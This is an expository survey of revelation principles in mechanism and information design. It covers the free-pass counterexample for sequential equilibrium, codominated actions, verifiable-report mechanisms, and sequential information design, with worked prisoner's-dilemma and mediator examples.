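Player 1 reports honestly in every case. After an ordinary recommendation, a mismatch leads to punishment whatever she reports. After a free pass, the chance that the mediator breaks his promise goes to zero as $k$ grows. In the limit, she never gains by lying.

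Suppose player 2 learns of a mismatch and the mediator advises her to punish. One explanation is that player 1 disobeyed an ordinary recommendation. There are two wrong actions she could have taken, so this has a probability of about $2/k^4$. The alternative takes three mistakes. The mediator sent a free pass, player 1 played C, and the mediator broke his promise. The signal also has to be p, so the probability is

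$$\frac1k\cdot\frac1k\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac1k=\frac{1}{2k^3}.$$

Three fairly common mistakes are together more likely than one extremely rare mistake. Including the cases where player 1 disobeyed an ordinary recommendation by playing C and then saw p, player 2's belief that punishment is justified is

$$q=\frac{k+1-1/k}{k+4-4/k}.$$

This is about 0.80 for $k=10$, 0.97 for $k=100$ and 0.997 for $k=1000$, and it approaches 1 as $k$ grows. Player 2 is therefore willing to punish, which deters player 1. In the limit the mediator never sends the free pass, so the designer gets exactly the outcome she wanted.

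The proof for Nash equilibrium would turn this into direct communication by removing the free pass and letting the mediator recommend A or B instead. But player 1 could then no longer tell a free pass from an ordinary recommendation, so the two situations would belong to one information set, and she would have to make each mistake with the same probability in both. Because ordinary recommendations are far more common, player 2 would attribute a mismatch to an ordinary recommendation. The conversion preserves what happens in equilibrium but removes a distinction that player 2's belief depended on.

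In this example, the mediator could use the message "play C" as the free pass, since he has no other use for it. The equilibrium wouldn't be canonical, because player 1 wouldn't obey, but it would need no new message. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that C must sometimes be a genuine recommendation, which rules out this trick as a general solution. In the extended example, some sequential equilibrium outcomes are unattainable under direct communication, whether or not the players are honest and obedient.

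### Codominated actions

Adding messages can't motivate some actions, because they make no sense whatever the player believes, or make sense only if she expects someone to do something senseless later. Myerson called such actions *codominated*. An action is codominated if no belief consistent with the player's own information can motivate it when she presumes that the others will avoid codominated actions in future.

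We can define codominated actions without circularity. Let $B$ be a collection of actions, specified for each player, period and private history of signals and actions. Consider any period and any probability distribution over the mediator's plans and the players' past histories under which he might recommend an action from $B$ in that period but will never recommend one later. If, for every such period and distribution, at least one player would gain by deviating when he recommends her an action from $B$, then all actions in $B$ are codominated. The full set of codominated actions is the union of all such collections. We can calculate it backwards from the last period.

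In the example, P is codominated after a match, because player 2 then knows that player 1 didn't play C, and punishing would lower her payoff by 1. P isn't codominated after a mismatch, because it is optimal if player 1 played C and saw p. Although C is codominated for player 1, player 2 can still believe that player 1 played it by mistake, because the definition rules out codominated actions only in the future.

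Myerson proved that the outcomes of sequential communication equilibria are exactly those of canonical Nash equilibria in which no player takes a codominated action, in or out of equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem extends this result to sequential equilibrium. An outcome is implementable in sequential equilibrium, under any communication system, if and only if it is the outcome of a canonical Nash equilibrium that avoids codominated actions. Direct communication plus one additional message per player in each period is always enough to implement it.

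A designer can normally use the revelation principle to find both which outcomes are possible and how little communication she needs to achieve them. For sequential equilibrium, she can still find all possible outcomes by studying direct communication, but she may need the extra message to achieve them in a sequential equilibrium. To find the outcomes, she deletes the codominated actions from the game and solves a finite list of linear inequalities for the canonical Nash equilibria of the remaining game.

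The hard part of the proof is showing that every outcome on this list is implementable. Sugaya and Wolitzky generalise the free pass. They take an equilibrium of the unmediated game that survives small mistakes in every action, and use the free pass to tell a player that this equilibrium is now being played. Her reports then almost certainly have no effect, so she has no reason to lie, and the mediator learns about everyone's mistakes. He can use what he learns to send, very rarely, the recommendations that give another player the belief she needs.

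Several surprises in a row make this harder, because the belief that justified an earlier recommendation may be incompatible with the belief needed now. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore add even rarer mistakes, in which the mediator recommends an action for no reason. After a new surprise, a player concludes that the earlier recommendation was one of these mistakes and that she might have done better to ignore it.

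### What if the mediator can't make mistakes?

The free pass works only because player 2 can believe that the mediator sent it by accident. This belief looks odd if the mediator is a computer program that the players trust completely. In *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication*, the mediator never errs, so a player who receives an unexpected message must conclude that another player has deviated. Direct communication is not enough under this assumption either. Gerardi and Myerson showed in 2007 that some outcomes of sequential communication equilibrium then cannot be achieved with any communication system, so the main theorem fails along with the revelation principle.

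Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, avoid sequential equilibrium for this reason. They study what can happen in a game when players receive additional signals that an analyst doesn't know about. These signals come from the game itself, not from a real mediator, so a player who receives an unexpected signal can't attribute it to someone's mistake in sending it. In the published version, *Information design in multistage games* (2023), they represent the source of these signals as a dummy player who knows everything and reports to an imaginary mediator. They can then apply the classical principle of Forges and Myerson for Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

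Whether a mediator can make mistakes is partly a question of interpretation. In a sequential equilibrium, players already explain surprises as mistakes that never happen in equilibrium. A designer who accepts this for the players has no strong reason to reject it for a human mediator. For an automated mediator, the stricter version, which rules out mediator mistakes, seems more appropriate.

### Games where direct communication is enough

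Sugaya and Wolitzky identify five classes of games in which the revelation principle holds for sequential equilibrium without an extra message.

| Class | Why the free pass isn't needed |
|---|---|
| No player can ever be certain that another has deviated | a player faces a surprise only after her own deviation |
| One player | there is nobody else whose deviations she has to interpret |
| Social learning: each player acts once, and her payoff depends only on her own action and an unknown state | changing what one player does after a surprise doesn't affect the others' incentives |
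| Pure adverse selection: the players only report, and the mediator chooses the allocation | the players have no actions that he needs to motivate |
| Pure moral hazard: payoffs add up over periods, and signals affect neither payoffs nor later signals | which actions are codominated doesn't depend on past signals and actions |

In the first four classes, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a canonical sequential equilibrium outcome. In the last class, which includes finitely repeated games with known payoffs, sequential equilibrium is stricter than Nash equilibrium, but direct communication still suffices.

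Pure adverse selection covers the usual problems of mechanism design, such as auctions and school assignment. In the counterexample, the mediator needed player 2 to carry out a punishment, and player 2 wanted evidence that only player 1 could provide. Under pure adverse selection, the mediator carries out everything himself. Each player's only action after her report is to accept what happens, and an action without an alternative can't be codominated. Every canonical Nash equilibrium therefore passes the test in the main theorem, and the construction that proves the theorem needs no free pass. A designer who wants a sequential equilibrium here can restrict herself to direct communication, at least if the game is finite.

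Much of the literature on dynamic mechanism design had relied on this without a proof. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Pavan, Segal and Toikka, who in 2014 restricted attention to direct mechanisms "following Myerson" without quite claiming that the restriction was without loss of generality. The 2014 model has no hidden actions, so the restriction is harmless, except that the model has a continuum of types and the theorem covers only finite games.

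In 2014, Kremer, Mansour and Perry cited Myerson for the revelation principle in a study of how to persuade people to try risky options, such as new commuting routes, so that others could learn from the results. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain in their 2019 draft that the principle does hold in this model because one commuter's choice doesn't affect another's payoff. If commuters chose routes repeatedly and slowed each other down, the principle might fail for sequential equilibrium.

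### A more permissive equilibrium

The revelation principle holds in all finite multistage games if we relax the restrictions on beliefs slightly. A *conditional probability system* specifies a probability $\mu(X\mid Z)$ for every event $X$ given every non-empty event $Z$, even if $Z$ has probability zero in equilibrium. It has to satisfy

$$\mu(X\mid Y)\,\mu(Y\mid Z)=\mu(X\mid Z)\quad\text{whenever }X\subseteq Y\subseteq Z\text{ and }Y\neq\varnothing.$$

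In a *conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, all players derive their beliefs from a single conditional probability system, and their strategies are optimal at every information set under those beliefs. The system covers the mediator's plan as well as the players' moves, as if the mediator had secretly picked a complete plan at the start and the players gradually learned which one.

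The difference from sequential equilibrium lies in which mistakes can go together. In a sequential equilibrium, player 1 can't be more likely to play C by mistake under one of the mediator's plans than under another if she can't tell the plans apart. A conditional probability system allows this. Consider three plans that all begin with a recommendation of A or B:

- the normal plan, which punishes every mismatch;
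- a lenient plan, which never punishes;
- a selective plan, which punishes only if player 1 reports C and p.

Suppose player 1's mistake C occurs most often with the lenient plan, less often with the selective plan, and least often with the normal plan. After playing C, she believes the mediator is using the lenient plan, so she gains nothing by lying in her report. If the mediator then advises player 2 to punish, player 2 can rule out the lenient plan. She finds the selective plan much more likely than the normal one and concludes that player 1 played C and saw p. Player 1's mistake serves the same purpose as the free pass, so the mediator doesn't have to send one.

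Nothing in the game links player 1's slip to the mediator's choice of plan, which is a reason to find these beliefs less convincing than those of sequential equilibrium. But Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a designer who can choose the communication system can implement the same outcomes under conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium as under sequential equilibrium, because the mediator can use messages to create whatever correlation the beliefs require. The same is true of any concept between the two in strictness. A designer who only wants to know which outcomes are achievable can therefore use conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the more permissive concept, with direct communication.

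### Hidden actions that produce information

Two revelation principles from late 2026 cover richer settings. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) considers agents whose hidden actions also determine what people learn later. For example, a firm's private research effort may affect both its present profit and the evidence available next year. The horizon may be infinite and types may be continuous, so the theorems for finite games don't apply.

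In each period, agents report, the mechanism publicly announces a recommended allocation and payments, and agents then privately choose their actions. The actual allocation, which may differ from the recommended one, determines future information. In the direct mechanism, agents report their entire private history, including past actions, rather than just their latest information.

The solution concept is *joint perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which requires an agent's plan for both reports and actions to be optimal before and after each report. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule in equilibrium, but after a deviation they only have to be consistent with what the agent has observed and what is possible under the rules of the game. This weak requirement would resolve the counterexample, because after a mismatch player 2 could believe that player 1 had played C and seen p. Nothing she has observed contradicts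 that belief.

Tian proves that a recommended allocation is implementable in some mechanism if and only if it is implementable in a direct mechanism with honest reports. Tian explicitly assumes that, for every equilibrium of the original mechanism, the direct mechanism admits beliefs under which each continuation, including each deviation, leads to the same distribution of future events as in the original. Under this assumption, the familiar proof works.

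The assumption thus covers the step that fails under sequential equilibrium, where the direct mechanism may not support the beliefs that the original relied on. Tian gives sufficient conditions for the assumption. Among other things, agents must hold matching beliefs at matching histories, and their *actual* choices must have the same distribution in both mechanisms. Matching the recommendations isn't enough, because a hidden deviation changes what everybody learns afterwards. A designer using the theorem has to verify these conditions for her own problem, and they come close to directly requiring that the conversion preserve incentives.

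### Reports that need evidence

An agent can't always claim to be any type she likes. For example, she can hide that she speaks French, but she can't pass a French test if she doesn't speak it. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves a revelation principle for such partly verifiable reports. The result is intended for AI systems that may conceal a capability but can't demonstrate one they lack, though it applies to any agent with the same constraint.

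Write $\tau\succeq\hat\tau$ if type $\tau$ can support every claim that type $\hat\tau$ can. In the direct mechanism, an agent of type $\tau$ may report only types in her *claim set*

$$C(\tau)=\{\hat\tau:\tau\succeq\hat\tau\}.$$

After the report, the mechanism sets the permitted actions and recommends one for each private signal the agent might receive next. She then observes her signal and acts, possibly in secret. Tian proves that an outcome is attainable in some mechanism if and only if honest and obedient play produces it in a direct mechanism with these claim sets. Because the agent can disobey after lying, honesty must be at least as good for her as any permitted false report followed by the best action for her true type.

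The result depends on how the evidence is structured, because it requires that if $\tau$ can imitate $\hat\tau$, then $\tau$ can also send every message that $\hat\tau$ can send. Green and Laffont showed in 1986 that the revelation principle can fail with verifiable reports, and an example with three types illustrates why. Suppose type 1 can claim to be type 1 or 2, type 2 can claim to be type 2 or 3, and type 3 can only tell the truth. Every type wants a prize, but the designer wants to give it only to types 2 and 3.

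If the designer asks for honest reports, she must reward a report of 2, and type 1 will then report 2. If she rewards only a report of 3, she gets the outcome she wants, but only because type 2 falsely claims to be type 3, which type 1 can't do. Tian's condition excludes this case because it would require type 1, who can imitate type 2, to be able to report 3 as well.

Tian's basic model has one agent, and equilibrium means her strategy is optimal after every possible history, given her beliefs about the world. She has no opponents whose mistakes she might need to interpret, so the problem that makes the principle fail under sequential equilibrium can't arise.

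## What if the designer also chooses who moves when?

Sugaya and Wolitzky's designer chooses how players communicate, but the game fixes when each of them acts. In *Sequential Information Design*, Doval and Ely (2020) take as given only the players' actions, the possible states of the world and the payoffs. They let the order of moves and what the players observe vary freely, and ask which outcomes can arise in an equilibrium of at least one of the resulting games. An analyst who doesn't know the rules can use the answer as a prediction that holds whatever the rules are, and a designer who can write the rules can use it as a list of the outcomes she can achieve.

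### Two prisoners and a lawyer

In the prisoner's dilemma below, C means staying silent and D means confessing. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 5, 5 | −10, 10 |
| D | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Both players confess if they choose simultaneously. They also confess if one visibly goes first, because the second mover confesses whatever she sees.

Cooperation becomes possible if neither player knows who goes first. Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, adapts an example by Nishihara in which the prisoners hire a lawyer to attend each prisoner's meeting with the prosecutor. The lawyer advises each prisoner to confess if the other has already confessed and to stay silent otherwise, and tells them nothing else.

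Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 goes first. If she is first and confesses, player 2 will confess too, and she gets 0 instead of 5. If she is second, player 2 has already stayed silent, and confessing gives her 10 instead of 5. She therefore follows the advice to stay silent if

$$p\,(5-0)\;\ge\;(1-p)\,(10-5).$$

Player 2's condition is the same with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped, so both conditions hold only at $p=1/2$. If the payoff from betraying a silent partner were 12 instead of 10, player 1 would need $p\ge 7/12$ and player 2 would need $p\le 5/12$, so no random order would satisfy both.

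Silence is strictly dominated here, yet both players choose it. Dominance holds the other player's action fixed, but in this tree the other player may react. Salcedo identifies a stronger condition that does rule an action out. Action $a_i$ *absolutely dominates* $a_i'$ if

$$\max_{a_{-i}}u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\;<\;\min_{a_{-i}}u_i(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

This is the comparison used in obvious dominance, applied to actions in the payoff table, so no reaction by the others could make $a_i'$ worth choosing.

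### Recommendations in an order the designer chooses

A *canonical extensive form* generalises the lawyer. A mediator picks an order, possibly at random, and visits the players one at a time. Each player receives a private recommendation and is then free to take any of her actions. Later recommendations can depend on what earlier players did. An equilibrium is obedient if everybody follows the recommendations.

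Doval and Ely's revelation result covers *admissible* trees, which meet three conditions explained below. An outcome can arise in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of some admissible tree if and only if it can arise in an obedient perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a canonical extensive form. Beliefs come from a conditional probability system, as in the more permissive concept that Sugaya and Wolitzky use. Doval and Ely call their main concept *coordinated equilibrium*, a name Salcedo had already used.

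The reduction from an arbitrary tree to a canonical one has roughly three steps.

1. Move all randomness to the start, so that chance draws a complete plan for everybody and each player learns only her own part.
2. Find the move at which each player settles her action, and let the mediator make all her other choices for her.
3. Replace the remaining move with a recommendation to take that action.

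In the supplement to *Sequential Information Design*, Doval and Ely prove that the first step works for perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Players in the original tree may attribute a surprise to a chance move that had probability zero. The initial draw therefore has to include such moves, still with probability zero, so that players can keep those beliefs.

Salcedo explains that the later steps work for Nash equilibrium because each player now learns only what she needs to carry out her part, and a player who knows less has fewer ways to profit from a deviation. Ruling out the empty threats that Nash equilibrium allows excludes few outcomes when the designer controls the order of moves and can choose what players believe after an unexpected move. Salcedo finds that with two players and no strictly dominated actions, sequential equilibrium allows the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium, at least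 approximately.

The last step only makes sense if each player settles her own action, knowingly and all at once. The three admissibility conditions ensure this:

- *No delegation.* A player's action is always settled by a move of her own.
- *Know your action.* When a player makes that move, she knows which action it settles.
- *No partial commitments.* A player can't rule out some of her actions while leaving herself a choice among the others.

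Admissible trees can still be complicated. A player may be able to wait and see what someone else does, or to hint at her plans before acting. Salcedo shows that such options add no new Nash outcomes.

For each condition, Doval and Ely give a tree that violates only that condition and has an equilibrium outcome no canonical form can reproduce.

### Letting someone else decide

The prisoner's dilemma above illustrates delegation. In a simple tree of this kind, player 1 can hand her decision to player 2, who must then choose the same action for both players.

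```
1 plays C ────── 2 plays C or D
1 plays D ────── 2 plays C or D
1 hands over ─┬─ 2 plays C for both:  (5, 5)
              └─ 2 plays D for both:  (0, 0)
```

If player 1 hands over the choice, player 2 chooses C for both, preferring 5 to 0. If player 1 plays C or D herself, player 2 confesses, and player 1 gets −10 or 0. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, therefore, player 1 hands over the choice and player 2 chooses C for both. This works however tempting betrayal is, as long as both players prefer mutual silence to mutual confession.

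A canonical form must satisfy the stronger inequalities from the lawyer's case. With the payoffs in the table, it barely satisfies them at $p=1/2$, so the counterexample needs a betrayal payoff above 10. With a payoff of 12, for example, delegation still achieves cooperation but no canonical form does.

The reduction fails because player 2 chose player 1's action. In a canonical form, the mediator has to recommend C to player 1 herself, so she can betray player 2, which she couldn't do after handing over the choice.

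### Not knowing what one has chosen

The second example has three players. Player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 chooses D or E, and player 3 chooses F or G. Player 2 is always better off with D. The table shows the payoffs of players 1 and 3 when player 2 plays D.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, −1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.5, −1 |

Player 1 can choose A or B openly, or choose a third move, $m$, which counts as A if a hidden coin toss lands heads and as B if it lands tails. When she chooses $m$, she doesn't know which action she is taking.

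Player 3 wants to play G against A and F against B. After $m$ the two are equally likely, so player 3 is indifferent and can mix evenly. Player 1 then expects

$$\frac{10+1+0+0.5}{4}=2.875.$$

If she openly chose A, player 3 would play G and she would get 1. If she openly chose B, player 3 would play F and she would get 0. So she chooses $m$.

To reproduce this outcome, a mediator would have to recommend B to her half the time. But whatever the other two do, B gives her at most 0.5 and A gives her at least 1, so A absolutely dominates B and she would disobey.

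The reduction fails here because a recommendation tells player 1 which action she is about to take. The move $m$ committed her to a lottery between A and B. She is glad to accept the lottery, but she would not play B if she knew that tails had come up.

### Giving up one option first

The last example goes back to Myerson's 1986 paper. Player 1 chooses T, M or B, and player 2 chooses L or R. If player 1 chooses T, both get 2 whatever player 2 does. The table shows the payoffs if player 1 chooses M or B.

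| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Suppose player 1 first decides whether to play T or give it up. If she gives it up, a public coin toss determines who chooses first, and the other player sees that choice before replying.

```
1 plays T:               (2, 2)
1 gives up T ─┬─ heads:  1 plays M or B, then 2 plays L or R
              └─ tails:  2 plays L or R, then 1 plays M or B
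```

After heads, player 1 plays M because player 2 will reply with L, and the payoffs are (5, 1). After tails, player 2 plays R because player 1's best remaining reply is B, and the payoffs are (1, 5). Each player expects 3 before the toss, so player 1 gives up T.

In a canonical form, the mediator would again have to recommend B half the time. Player 1 would get at most 1 by obeying and could get 2 by playing T, so T absolutely dominates B. Without B, player 2 cannot get more than 2. So no canonical form can give both players 3, although both prefer that to the payoffs from T.

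This time the reduction fails when it merges player 1's two moves into one. In the original tree, T is no longer available when she chooses between M and B, but after the merge she can still choose T when she receives a recommendation to play B.

### When does splitting a decision create a commitment?

Splitting player 1's decision matters here because, between her two moves, she learns the result of the coin toss and, after tails, player 2's choice. The designer therefore can't coalesce the moves. If player 1 learned neither, the designer could coalesce them without changing the Nash equilibrium outcomes. T would then strictly dominate B, and player 1 would never play B in equilibrium.

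With the split, giving up T only has to be worthwhile on average, which it is because 3 is more than 2. But player 1 will obey a single recommendation only if doing so is worthwhile once she knows what it is. The mediator can't recommend the good and bad halves of the deal together, because player 1 would accept the good half and refuse the bad one. The hidden coin toss in the previous example works the same way, although player 1 makes only one move there.

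Splitting a player's choice into stages may reveal something to other players even if it reveals nothing new to the player choosing. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies a leader who first commits to a subset of her actions and then chooses an action within it, while the follower sees only the subset. The possible outcomes are the same as if the leader chose an action directly and the designer told the follower which subset contained it. This equivalence uses subgame perfection for the two-stage choice and a refinement of sequential equilibrium for the direct choice. Under the refinement, a follower who sees an unexpected subset must believe that the leader chose sensibly within it.

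Whether a designer can restrict herself to canonical forms therefore depends on whether the players can bind themselves. If they can sign contracts, appoint agents or destroy options, the three conditions may exclude outcomes that matter, and an analyst who relies on canonical forms would wrongly call these outcomes impossible.

### When only the information can change

Makris and Renou keep the order of moves fixed in *Information design in multistage games*. They start from a multistage *base game* and consider all its *expansions*, in which players receive extra signals about states, earlier signals and earlier actions. This suits situations with known rules, such as a central bank's weekly auctions, where an outsider knows the format but not what the banks know. An earlier version, *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, contrasts such situations with the Brexit negotiations, for which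 it was hard to write down a base game.

They characterise the possible outcomes by generalising *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, which Bergemann and Morris defined for games with a single stage in 2016. An imaginary mediator knows everything that has happened so far and privately recommends an action to each player at every stage. The recommendations form a Bayes correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying when the others obey. For a base game $\Gamma$, Makris and Renou prove that

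$$\mathrm{BCE}(\Gamma)=\bigcup_{\Gamma'\text{ an expansion of }\Gamma}\mathrm{BNE}(\Gamma'),$$

where the left side is the set of Bayes correlated equilibrium outcomes and the right side collects the Bayes–Nash equilibrium outcomes of all expansions. The same argument works for any solution concept that has a revelation principle, including conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

In their main example, player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice.

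| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

B is strictly dominant for player 1, so the only equilibrium of the base game is (B, R), which gives both players a payoff of 1. If the designer shows player 2 what player 1 did, player 1 plays T, player 2 replies with L, and both get a payoff of 2.

Player 1 can do better still if player 2 learns less. Suppose the mediator recommends T or B to player 1 with equal probability, then recommends L to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and R if she didn't. When player 2 hears L, he thinks T and B are equally likely. L then gives him 1 on average, the same as R, so he obeys. Player 1 obeys a recommendation of B because it gives her 3. She also obeys a recommendation of T, which gives her 2, because if she switched to B, player 2 would play R and she would get only 1.

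Player 1 now gets 5/2 on average and player 2 gets 1. No information could give player 1 more, because player 2 can always secure 1 by playing R. To turn the recommendations into information, the designer gives player 1 a private signal, t or b, and tells player 2 only whether player 1's action matched the signal.

This mediator must observe player 1's action. If the mediator relied on reports, player 1 could play B and claim to have played T, and only (B, R) would remain.

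Let $\mu(a_1,a_2)$ be the probability of each pair of actions. A distribution is possible in this example exactly when

$$\mu(T,L)\ge\mu(B,L),\qquad \mu(B,R)\ge\mu(T,R),\qquad \mu(T,L)\ge\mu(T,R).$$

The first two inequalities make player 2 willing to play L or R when the mediator recommends it. The third ensures that player 1's expected payoff when she is told to play T is at least 1, which is what she would get if she played B and player 2 played R.

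If player 2 moves first, and neither player sees the other's move in the base game, the payoff table stays the same but the only possible outcome is (B, R). Player 2 can no longer respond to player 1's move, so player 1 plays B. This reversal is Thompson's interchange of moves, which changes nothing in a game whose information is fixed. It matters when the designer can add information, because the order of moves determines who can learn about whom. For the same reason, a designer who applies the one-stage definition to the payoff table finds only (B, R) and misses the other outcomes that are possible when player 1 moves first.

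Doval and Ely also leave the order of moves open, which allows still more outcomes. Suppose that half the time player 1 goes first and the players choose T and then L, and half the time player 2 goes first and they choose R and then T. When player 1 is told to play T, she doesn't know whether she is first. Obeying gives her 2 or 0, an average of 1. Playing B also gives her 1, because player 2 either has already played R or will play it as a punishment. Player 2 obeys a recommendation of R because, if he played L instead, the mediator would recommend B to player 1 and he would get 0. If player 1 always went first, the same mix of outcomes would fail the second inequality, because player 2 would infer from a recommendation of R that player 1 had played T, and he would switch to L.

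Makris and Renou fix the order of moves, but they let players' actions influence later states, which Doval and Ely's framework doesn't allow. They must then ensure that the extra signals only give players information. In one example, a single player wants tomorrow's state to be good. Action 0 makes it good with probability 1/2 and action 1 with probability 1/6. No advance information can raise her chance above 1/2, because the state is determined only after she acts.

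But suppose she first sees a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the chance of a good state then depends on both the signal and her action.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The player can succeed with probability 2/3 by matching her action to the signal, even though each action's chance of success, averaged over the signals, is the same as before. The signal helps to cause the state rather than only adding information, so Makris and Renou don't count this as an expansion, and even a mediator who knows everything that has happened couldn't reproduce it with recommendations.
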